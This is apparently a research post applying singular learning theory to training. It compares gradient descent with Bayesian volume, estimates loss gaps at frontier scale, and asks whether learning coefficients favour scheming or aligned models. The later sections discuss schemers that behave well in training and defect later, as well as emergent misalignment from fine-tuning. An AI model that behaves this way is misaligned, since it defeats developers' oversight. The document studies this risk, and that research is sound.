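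*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common version of gradient descent, on modular arithmetic. Both kinds generalised. After they had also memorised some noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, both before and after the noise. AdamW had therefore found networks unlike the typical ones, a difference that accuracy before the noise could miss.

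The Wang–Landau method could rank the two bracket rules if Q counted correct answers on strings like ))(( instead of ordinary test examples. It would then measure the volumes of counting and nesting from the networks near each end of the scale, without starting from a trained network. None of these studies included this experiment.

### Starting points, saddles and step size

The probability that gradient descent ends in a region depends on how many starting points lead there, which can differ from the region's own volume. Suppose a single weight ranges from 0 to 10, with flat valleys of equal loss from 0 to 1 and from 7 to 10, and a ridge between them at 6. Sampling by volume finds the second valley 75% of the time because it is three times as wide. But gradient descent from a uniformly random starting point ends in the first valley 60% of the time, because every starting point below 6 leads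 there.

Training is path dependent if its result depends on the starting weights or the order of the data. Levine describes networks that learn the multiplication tables of groups, a generalisation of modular addition. They build their answers from a few wave-like components, and which components they use varies with the random seed. The retrained bracket networks, some of which counted brackets while others checked nesting, may be another example. Variation between seeds doesn't contradict the volume hypothesis, because sampling by volume would also give varied results. Testing the hypothesis means checking whether each solution appears as often as its volume predicts. Levine lists working out the frequencies for groups as an open problem.

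Gradient descent also learns some patterns before others. In a two-layer linear network with suitable starting weights, each independent pattern in the data has a strength s, and the network's copy of it, a, grows according to

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow while a is close to zero. If τ = 1 and a starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 2 after 1.9 units of time, and one of strength 1 after 3.5.

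Before learning each new pattern, the network stays near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that smaller starting weights lengthen these periods in proportion to the logarithm of the inverse of the weights' scale. Researchers have proved similar results for some nonlinear two-layer networks, but *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes a proof for the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

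When two mechanisms reach the same loss, the order of learning can determine which one the network adopts. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, for example, the faster mechanism leaves little for the other to learn. This order depends on the mechanisms' strengths and starting weights, neither of which depends on the volume of the final regions.

The noise in SGD could in principle counteract these effects by spreading the network over weight space. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes when this would happen. If the noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points, SGD would be a form of Langevin sampling. At the right noise level, it would then reach each minimum with probability proportional to its Bayesian evidence, e^(−F), where F is the minimum's free energy.

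Real gradient noise varies with the network's parameters and disappears where they fit every example exactly. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that this noise did not fundamentally change the path from saddle to saddle. For a single pattern, the final distribution was the same as without gradient noise, unless the training labels contained random errors. With such errors, it approximated a Boltzmann distribution, which has the same exponential form as a Bayesian posterior.

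The growth equation assumes infinitely small steps. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) reports that this approximation gets worse in two-layer linear networks as the steps get larger or the batches smaller. Large steps also prevent gradient descent from converging to minima where the curvature is too high. In a direction with curvature μ, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ημ, so the network overshoots further each time if μ is above 2/η. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Matrix Factorization Beyond the Edge of Stability* that the largest curvature often settles near this limit during training.

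This limit can rule out part of a region. With a step size of 0.02, the limit is 100. On the loss (uv − 1)², gradient descent can then settle at u = v = 1, where the curvature is 4, but not at u = 10 and v = 0.1, where it is about 200. Only the direction with the highest curvature matters for this limit, so gradient descent could settle in a region with a curvature of 1 in 100 directions, where λ is 50, but not in one with a curvature of 300 in one direction and none in the others, where λ is 1/2.

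### The opposing staircases problem

Linear networks may be simple enough for an exact comparison between gradient descent and the Bayesian theory. Their loss falls in steps as they learn one pattern after another. Levine's "opposing staircases" problem is whether some version of the local learning coefficient (λ) rises each time the loss drops. The estimated λ rose this way in Chen and colleagues' polygon networks. A proof would link the path of gradient descent to λ, but it would not show which of two equal-loss solutions training reaches.

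One difficulty is defining the learning coefficient at a saddle. Around a minimum of the loss, the volume of parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum shrinks to zero as ε does. Around a saddle it doesn't, because some nearby settings have a lower loss than the saddle. For the loss u² − v², these settings fill half of a square centred on the origin, so the volume is at least half the square's area however small ε is. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. For u² − v², their area shrinks like ε·ln(1/ε), which gives an exponent of 1.

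Under this definition, the exponent cannot rise in steps as a two-layer linear network learns. Near any saddle, a boundary of settings with the same loss as the saddle separates settings with higher loss from those with lower loss. The settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's form a layer around this boundary. The layer's volume is at least proportional to ε, so the exponent cannot exceed 1. In a two-layer linear network, the exponent is already 1 at the first saddle, before the network has learned any patterns.

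## At frontier dataset sizes, do loss gaps outweigh differences in learning coefficient?

In pretraining, even a tiny difference in loss outweighs a moderate difference in the learning coefficient λ. With 15 trillion tokens, a mechanism whose λ is lower by 100 loses its advantage if its loss is higher by 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, so λ can matter more there.

The break-even point comes from setting the two-term log-odds formula to zero. If one region has the lower λ and the other has the lower loss, they are equally probable when

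ΔL = Δλ · ln n / n,

where ΔL and Δλ are the sizes of the two gaps.

The research group Epoch AI lists 15 trillion training tokens for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), 30 trillion for Llama 4 (April 2025) and 36 trillion for Qwen3 (April 2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and vary a lot, so the 100,000 examples in the table are only an illustration.

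| n | Gap that cancels Δλ = 100 | Gap that cancels Δλ = 1,000,000 | Δλ needed to offset a gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 examples | 0.012 | 115 | 9 |
| 1 billion tokens | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.02 | 48,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 490 million |
| 33 trillion tokens | 9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 billion |

Over 15 trillion tokens, a learning coefficient gap of 100 offsets about 3,030 nats of total loss. Doubling the probability of the right token lowers the loss by 0.69 nats, so the more accurate mechanism makes up the gap if it does this for about 4,400 tokens in the whole dataset. If the coefficient gap is a million, it needs to do this for 44 million tokens, or three in every million.

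With 100,000 fine-tuning examples, a learning coefficient gap of 100 equals a total loss gap of 1,150 nats. To offset it, the more accurate mechanism would have to give the right response twice the probability the other mechanism does in about one example in 60.

### Loss gaps too small to measure

Comparisons between training runs can resolve differences of about a thousandth of a nat at best. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports loss differences in thousandths of a nat for language models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. At one model size, a variant's loss was 0.001 nats lower than that of the standard of comparison, but the researchers did not count this as a reliable improvement. They also found that storing the weights in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision lowered the loss of a common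 baseline by 0.08 to 0.15 nats.

Random variation between runs is often larger than a thousandth of a nat. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model repeatedly. Changing only the starting weights moved the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the data order moved it by 0.016. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 between runs of a 300-million-parameter model. These models are far smaller than frontier models, but the variation would have to shrink by a factor of tens of millions before a gap of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ became visible.

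Testing two finished networks on the same text is more precise, because much of the variation cancels. But if the gap between their losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an average gap of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens, or 16,000 times the pretraining dataset. In principle, developers could avoid this sampling error by running both networks on every training token, since the posterior depends on the training loss. But the formula compares the lowest losses in the two regions, and training normally stops above them.

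Chance also affects which region has the lower training loss. With the same standard deviation of 0.1, two mechanisms that are equally good on average would typically differ by about 390,000 nats over 15 trillion tokens. A coefficient gap of 13,000 would produce the same difference. A gap of 100 would outweigh chance only if the standard deviation were below 0.0008, which would require the two mechanisms to make almost the same prediction for nearly every token.

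Watanabe's conditions exclude such chance differences by requiring all the best parameter settings to make the same predictions. Two mechanisms could meet this requirement exactly, like the Turing machines of Murfet and Troiani that compute the same function in different ways, and λ could then separate them at any dataset size. At pretraining scale, "equal loss" has to mean nearly identical predictions, because two networks whose measured losses agree to three decimal places may still be billions of nats apart over the whole dataset.

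### Counting the data

The formula treats tokens as independent samples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) treats each whole sequence as one sample. If a sequence has 4,096 tokens, 15 trillion tokens make about 3.7 billion sequences, and ln n falls from 30.3 to 22.0. The total loss stays the same because a sequence's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. The loss gap that cancels a Δλ of 100 therefore falls only from 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

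Different documents can also repeat the same information. If the 15 trillion tokens contain only as much evidence as 15 billion independent ones, the break-even gap rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats, which is still 6,000 times smaller than a thousandth of a nat.

Gradient descent may also give the data less weight than Bayes' rule does. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* allows for this by rescaling each Bayesian update. This amounts to using an inverse temperature β, like the one in the estimator for λ, so nβ replaces n in the break-even formula. A coefficient gap of 100 could then offset a loss gap of 0.001 only if nβ were below about 1.4 million, which would require gradient descent to give 15 trillion tokens less weight than Bayes' rule gives 1.4 million.

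The right value of β for a frontier model is unknown. In the regression and mouse experiments, gradient descent kept the simpler solution for longer than the posterior would have, which is consistent with a β below 1. But the noise in gradient descent varies across weight space, so no single β is likely to describe it well.

### Terms that grow with the model

The two-term formula also omits constants, and these can be large in a large model. For a regular minimum with d parameters, Levine gives the volume factor

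(2π/n)^(d/2) · det(I)^(−1/2),

where I is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The two-term formula keeps only the power of n. What it leaves out stays bounded as n grows but can still grow with d.

With a Gaussian prior of width σ centred near the minimum, a direction with curvature μ adds ½·ln(nμσ²) to the free energy, but the two-term formula includes only ½·ln n. If two regions each have 2 billion constrained directions, both have a learning coefficient λ of one billion. If the curvatures in one region are 1% higher, their free energies differ by about 10 million nats. With 15 trillion tokens, a gap of 330,000 in λ would produce the same difference.

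A loss gap of 7 × 10⁻⁷ would cancel even this. The omitted constants could therefore easily reverse a ranking by λ at equal loss, but offsetting a measurable loss gap would take a much larger difference in volume. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4*, a gap of 0.001 nats adds up to 33 billion nats over the pretraining data. This is only about 0.02 nats for each of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, so a region 2% wider in every direction would offset it. But two mechanisms that differ in only a few components are unlikely to differ in width throughout the network.

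### Whether the expansion applies yet

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* also points out that the free energy expansion keeps the number of parameters fixed while the amount of data, n, goes to infinity. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had about 21 training tokens per parameter. Hu and colleagues measure their training budgets in multiples of 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for compute-optimal training. If developers enlarge models and datasets together in this way, n never becomes much larger than the number of parameters.

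*Learning zero and what SLT gets wrong about it*, a forum post, shows how slowly the large-n limit can arrive. In its example, a layer of 128 tanh units without biases learns to output zero for every input. The loss is the sum of the squares of infinitely many components of the network's output, and these squares shrink very quickly along the series. A component whose square is about 10⁻²⁰ hardly affects the posterior until n approaches 10²⁰. The network therefore has few effective degrees of freedom at realistic dataset sizes. In a sampling experiment, the estimated λ grew roughly as the square of ln n.

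The post originally gave the limiting value of λ as 64. A commenter pointed out that the true value is much lower, and the author agreed. It is at most 5.7 by Kurumadani's bound for spare tanh units, so the estimate should level off with much less data than the post first suggested. The author maintains that the basic problem remains, but the commenter doubts that the problem is general, because λ in a two-layer linear network doesn't have to grow with width.

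Scaling laws also suggest that large models are not yet in the regime where λ is constant. In theory, the expected excess loss on new data is λ/n, so if λ is constant, ten times as much data should divide the excess loss by ten. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the usual observation that loss falls as a power of the dataset size. If the power were 0.3, for example, ten times as much data would only halve the excess loss, and the implied λ would rise fivefold. The count of constrained directions in Pythia-1B rose by similar factors as the scale became finer.

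The break-even loss gap is smaller if λ grows with dataset size. If the coefficients of both regions grow in proportion to n^0.7, integrating their difference over the log of dataset size up to n gives Δλ/0.7 instead of Δλ·ln n, where Δλ is the difference at n. At 15 trillion tokens, the break-even loss gap would then be about 1/21 of the formula's value.

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) predicts a 1/n slope only at large n, which it calls the refinement regime. Even there, networks trained with the Adam optimiser fell short of the predicted slope because they missed about 5% of the weakest features. Real language models may never reach such a regime. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that neural networks generally can't represent the true distribution exactly, and that there are few theoretical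 results for such cases.

### When a simple misaligned solution could win

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the log-odds formula to argue that training could produce a misaligned model even when the data favour an aligned one. They compare a simple but misaligned solution with a complex but aligned solution that has a lower loss. If the omitted terms cancel, the misaligned one is more probable as long as

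n / ln n < Δλ / ΔL.

They expect such a trade-off because human values involve many rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. Even if a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications pointed to a single way of behaving, a shortcut could comply with them on most training inputs while using fewer effective parameters.

Suppose a shortcut fails on one fine-tuning example in a thousand and loses 5 nats each time, so ΔL is 0.005. If its λ is 100 lower than the alternative's, the posterior favours the shortcut up to about 250,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the shortcut loses 500 nats through its errors but gains about 1,150 from its lower λ. With a million, it loses 5,000 and gains only about 1,380.

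After 15 trillion tokens of pretraining, a shortcut with the same loss gap per token would need a λ about 2.5 billion lower to be favored over the aligned solution. Simple but wrong rules could still survive pretraining if they concern very rare situations. If the two solutions differed on only 500 tokens, by 5 nats each, the aligned solution's total loss would be 2,500 nats lower, and a λ lower by 100 would be enough to favor the wrong rule.

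Differences in learning coefficient might also outweigh loss gaps at the beginning of pretraining. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent behaves at each step like the posterior given some number of samples, and that this number increases during training. If the number is simply the tokens seen so far, the posterior would favour a solution with a λ lower by a million and a loss higher by 0.001 for the first 24 billion tokens. This is less than 0.2% of a run with 15 trillion tokens, so it would matter only if the network then got stuck in that solution.

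Fine-tuning therefore seems the likeliest stage for the argument to apply, but the formula is also less reliable there. It assumes a broad prior over weight space, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained network. We can account for this by using the posterior from pretraining as the prior for fine-tuning. In a direction that 15 trillion tokens have already constrained, 100,000 fine-tuning examples with the same curvature then add only about 3 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the free energy, compared with about 5.8 nats in a direction that pretraining left free. Since only the free directions add much to the free energy of a complex solution, the gap in λ between two complete networks could greatly overstate the advantage of the simpler one.

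Fine-tuning doesn't follow this calculation exactly either, because developers usually train on the new examples without weighing them against all the old ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite research showing that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, and suggest it changes the network only superficially. If so, fine-tuning may adjust whatever mechanism pretraining produced instead of selecting between mechanisms again.

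It is also unclear what n should be in modern post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning. A single model then learns to match the experts' output probabilities on text it generates itself. In the theory of Elliott and colleagues, the scale of the rewards matters as much as the number of episodes during reinforcement learning. When one model learns from another's probabilities, each token can provide more information than a single right answer would. The number of fine-tuning examples alone therefore doesn't determine how large a loss gap a difference in λ could offset.

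## How much of a large model's learning coefficient could its goals account for?

A model's goals probably account for a tiny share of its learning coefficient λ, although nobody has measured that share. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from fine-tuning, where researchers have changed how large language models behave on many topics by training only a few thousand numbers. But even a tiny share could decide which of two models is more probable under the posterior, because their odds depend on the absolute difference in λ.

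### What a goal adds to λ

If two settings of one network's weights give it the same knowledge, skills and training loss but different goals, the goal's contribution is the difference between their learning coefficients, Δλ. If each goal constrains 500 directions in weight space, each adds 250 to λ, but Δλ is zero, so the goals don't affect the ranking.

Isolating one part of the network won't give Δλ, because a goal makes use of concepts that the model also needs for other purposes. Suppose ten weights encode the concept of honesty and an eleventh connects it to the model's choices. A network that used the concept only to make choices would have 11 constrained directions and a λ of 5.5. One that used it only to predict text would have ten, and a λ of 5. A network that does both still has 11 constrained directions, so its λ is 5.5 and not 10.5. The goal adds 5.5 if the network has to learn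 the concept for it, but only 0.5 if the network knows the concept already. (Separate estimates for the attention heads in Pythia-1B also failed to add up to the joint estimate.)

A toy analysis by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger treats a model's goal as a separate part. It adds up the complexity of the world model, the optimisation procedure and the goal, and lets only the goal vary. Carlsmith doubts that real models divide so cleanly. For example, a schemer has to work out when to behave well and when to defect, and this reasoning may need its own parameters. Two models with different goals would then also differ in skills, and Δλ would include both differences.

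### Pointing to a concept the model already has

Carlsmith gives a rough upper limit on how many parameters a model could save by leaving out a concept such as honesty. A model with a trillion parameters has plausibly learned at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. If these take up at most 1% of its parameters, they use an average of at most a million each, so leaving one out would save at most about a millionth of the network. But a scheming model would still need the concept of honesty to understand what its developers want. It would therefore save only the extra parameters needed to make it pursue a concept it has already learned, and Carlsmith expects this number to be extremely small.

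Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to a typical concept takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest. In a trillion-parameter model, that is at most one twenty-billionth of the parameters. Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on this picture of pointers, and it shouldn't carry much weight in estimates of λ either.

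A 50-bit label changes the posterior log-odds by at most 35 nats, while 50 constrained weights add 25 to λ, which changes the log-odds by about 760 nats at 15 trillion tokens. The weights have a larger effect because the data fix each one to a precision of about 22 bits. If every pointer uses the same number of weights, switching from one concept to another changes only the values of those weights, so Δλ is zero and the choice of goal affects the posterior only through the constant c.

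### How few numbers can change a model

Fine-tuning can need few degrees of freedom. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa while confining its weights to a random low-dimensional slice of weight space. RoBERTa-Large, with 335 million parameters, needed only 207 adjustable numbers to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 774 on a similar test with pairs of questions. The smaller RoBERTa-Base needed 896 on each test. Urdshals and colleagues say it is unclear how this "intrinsic dimension" relates to the effective dimension of the whole model. Since the larger model needed fewer numbers, the two may not move in the same direction.

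In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters. Their method keeps the directions in which each weight matrix already acts most strongly and learns only how to recombine them, using a few numbers shared across layers. With reinforcement learning, training 13 numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems from 76% to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. In another experiment in the paper, the same model scored 88.2% on the same test before this training, so some of the gain may come from how the test was run. But across six maths tests, training 196 numbers gave 87% of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

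The result depends on the model. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) tried the same method on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the smallest settings, accuracy on the two main tasks changed by at most 1.9 points. A few numbers presumably suffice only when the model can nearly do the task already.

Similarly small edits can change a model's general conduct as well as a skill like maths. Many studies of these edits use LoRA adapters, which add a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix. A rank-1 adapter responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds a multiple of one direction to its output. For one matrix of Gemma 2 9B, such an adapter has about 18,000 parameters.

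In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in a particular way, such as taking risks, then asked them to describe themselves. They compared a rank-1 adapter on one layer with rank-32 adapters on every layer, and also tried adding a single trained vector to the activations. The table shows the proportion of answers that described the trained behaviour correctly.

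| Trained behaviour | Rank 1, one layer | Rank 32, all layers | One vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky economic choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Getting a user to say "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Getting a user to say "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The vector for Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias term, so the vector also counts as an edit to the weights.

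*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) suggests why so little is enough. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters on Gemma 3 12B and found that an adapter's corrections to the activations pointed in nearly the same direction on every token, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The adapter had in effect learned to add one vector. They hypothesize that the base model already represents the relevant concept, such as caution, and that fine-tuning only pushes the activations towards it. In another task, different random seeds gave quite different vectors for the same function. Many different vectors therefore seem able to point to one concept, which would increase the volume of the corresponding region of parameter space.

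### Edits that make a model misbehave

Emergent misalignment is closer to a change of goal. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies ten features of GPT-4o that have this effect. Strengthening a single feature made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better.

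Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they then replaced the outputs of five of the 576 attention heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model. Replacing random heads from the same layers did much less. The test used only nine prompts. Some misalignment remained, so the five heads can't be the whole mechanism.

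Researchers usually impose the low rank themselves, which matters because rank may affect what the model learns. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), a rank-1 adapter made Qwen2.5-32B more broadly misaligned than higher-rank adapters did, and by rank 64 the effect had almost disappeared. With higher-rank adapters, the model learned the narrow skill more precisely. This result comes from one learning rate and one random seed, and smaller models showed hardly any misalignment at any rank. If the result holds up, a low-rank change can be enough to produce broad misconduct even when less restricted training doesn't learn that change.

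Some changes also seem to take far more parameters to specify. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) examines a 3-billion-parameter model after full fine-tuning on multi-step travel procedures. The changes to its weight matrices had a mean effective rank of 888, and the best rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of their squared size. Full fine-tuning may spread a change more widely than necessary, so these figures don't establish the minimum rank needed. But a goal that requires new procedures, like a schemer's reasoning about when to defect, could take many more parameters to specify than a pointer.

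### Comparison with what the whole model stores

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store by training small transformers on random strings. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorizing them. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for facts seen 1,000 times and 1 bit for facts seen 100 times. It notes that such figures come from particular dataset sizes.

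At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 7.6 billion parameters could store about 27 billion bits. Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold at most 208 bits, or about one part in 130 million of that capacity. In Gemma 2 9B, a vector of 3,584 such numbers holds at most two millionths of the model's capacity.

Storage can also give a rough estimate of λ. At 15 trillion tokens, each unit of λ adds about 44 bits to the λ·ln n term. If this term accounted for all 27 billion bits, λ would be about 600 million. This estimate is speculative, because it ignores the constants and assumes that the model is full, but it is more plausible than the estimates in the hundreds for Pythia. If λ were 300, a goal that contributed 50 units would account for a sixth of the total.

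The number of trainable parameters is a crude measure of what fine-tuning adds. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the added information directly. The method is to record the model's loss on each fine-tuning example just before training on it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. If the loss on a yes-or-no choice starts at one bit and falls steadily to zero over 20 examples, the total is about 10 bits. Bringing out an ability the model already has should take much less information than teaching a new one.

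This measure fits the idea that a goal requires little extra complexity given everything else the model has learned. But it averages over the training distribution, so anything learned about rare inputs adds little to it. A goal that affected behaviour only in rare situations would barely change the measure, even if those situations were the ones that mattered.

### Why a small edit doesn't bound Δλ

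The size of an edit limits how much information it takes to turn one model into another, but a small edit can still change the learning coefficient λ a lot. This is because λ depends on how far the weights can vary around the resulting model. Suppose a network contains two modules that give the same answers on the training data, and a single weight determines which one reaches the output. The unused module's weights are free to vary. If one module depends on 20 weights and the other on 1,020, changing that single weight moves λ from about 10 to about 510, or back again.

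If researchers train only 13 parameters, the learning coefficient within that 13-dimensional slice can't exceed 6.5 at an ordinary quadratic minimum. But this bound holds the other 7.6 billion weights fixed, while the whole model's learning coefficient, λ, depends on how all the weights can vary together.

The size of the edit needed to produce a skill also depends on the training method. On the maths problems, supervised training with 120 numbers reached 84%, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. The researchers estimate that supervised training needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning, because the model also has to absorb irrelevant details of the example answers.

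A better test would apply the same edit to many parameter settings around the original model, not just to the model itself. Under a flat prior, shifting a whole region by a fixed amount leaves its volume unchanged. If nearly all the shifted settings had low loss and the new goal, the new goal's region would be at least about as large as the old one. Applying the reverse edit to settings around the new model would test whether the old goal's region is at least about as large as the new one. Both models would have to fit the same data equally well, but a model fine-tuned on harmful advice generally fits its original training data less well than before.

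A model's behavior may also change without its goal changing. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misaligned models behaved worst on prompts similar to their fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance from the data and harmfulness was −0.73. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern. In one model, removing the direction associated with insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, so Haseeb and Tahir's three models may share heads partly because all three learned from bad advice.

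A general goal should also guide behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and suggest that the models may have adopted separate personas for different contexts. These experiments may therefore measure the complexity of a habit more than that of a goal.

### A tiny share can still be a large difference

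Suppose, for illustration, that a model's λ is about 10⁸ and differs by 50 between two possible goals. That difference is only 0.00005% of the total, but at 15 trillion tokens it shifts the log-odds between the goals by 50 × 30.3, or about 1,500 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 10⁶⁵⁹. Adding a billion more constrained directions to both versions of the model would make the share smaller but leave the odds unchanged.

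The next table applies the same arithmetic to the numbers above, assuming that each parameter constrains exactly one extra direction. Real edits need not work this way, as the example with the switch shows, so the results are not estimates of how much any goal adds to the learning coefficient.

| Extra parameters | Δλ | Share of a λ of 10⁸ | Shift in log-odds at 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
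| 13, as in the maths experiment | 6.5 | 0.0000065% | 200 nats |
| 50, Carlsmith's limit for a pointer | 25 | 0.000025% | 760 nats |
| 3,584, one vector in Gemma 2 9B | 1,792 | 0.0018% | 54,000 nats |
| 1 million, Carlsmith's limit for a concept | 500,000 | 0.5% | 15 million nats |
| 10 million, rank-1 adapters throughout a 32B model | 5 million | 5% | 150 million nats |

The last row is based on *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025), which describes adapters with less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model they modify. For a model with 32 billion parameters, 0.03% is still nearly 10 million.

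A 1% error in estimating a λ of 10⁸ is a million units, which is 20,000 times the gap of 50 and larger than every Δλ in the table except the last. To detect the gap, researchers would need errors well below one part in two million, unless the two estimates shared most of their errors. Sampling only the components that the edit changes could miss most of the difference. In the two-module network, for example, the edit changes one switch, but the thousand directions it constrains are elsewhere.

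## Would the ranking favour schemers or aligned models?

A ranking by volume or learning coefficient (λ) could favour either schemers or aligned models, and nobody has measured which. If many different goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training, the parameters that hold its goal can vary freely, which lowers λ. But a schemer also has to reason about its training and when to defect. If this reasoning needs parameters that an aligned model could leave free, it raises λ.

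### Counting possible goals

Carlsmith imagines a model that earns reward in training for collecting gold coins. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal. It can value the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward it gets within the current episode. An episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to do well. A schemer can value almost anything that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, all these goals lead to the same performance. There are then more possible schemers than non-schemers, so according to the "strict counting argument", training will probably produce a schemer.

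Carlsmith doubts the last step, because it treats gradient descent as equally likely to select any of these models. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is a poor guide to where someone who prefers Mexican food will eat. The argument also leaves out how strongly training selects. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent at least halves the set of goals still possible. Then 100 extra steps, a small number in a large training run, are enough to overcome the difference.

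Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument". The argument is that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal. After considering many other factors, Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its situation and was trained by standard methods.

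Carlsmith also notes that the set of possible goals seems infinite, so comparing kinds of goal requires a measure instead of a count. Parameter volume is one such measure.

### Choosing the simplest goal

The simplicity argument also starts from the variety of goals that would motivate scheming. If gradient descent favours simple algorithms, it can find the simplest of these goals, while a non-schemer's goal has to match what training rewards. Carlsmith illustrates this with a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list. Suppose the intended goal is number 12,634 and reward is number 35,364. If one of the first hundred concepts would motivate scheming, the model can point to it with a shorter number.

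Carlsmith expects the saving to be very small, at most about 50 parameters in the example with 2⁵⁰ concepts. The argument also leads to odd predictions. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins could end up with it. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because they don't account for the path that training takes.

Evan Hubinger argues more confidently that training would favour schemers in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). In one part of the talk, Hubinger assumes that training has little path dependence, so the result depends mainly on properties of the final algorithm, such as its simplicity and speed. Hubinger also assumes that developers test the model so thoroughly that it has to understand exactly what they want and do it throughout training.

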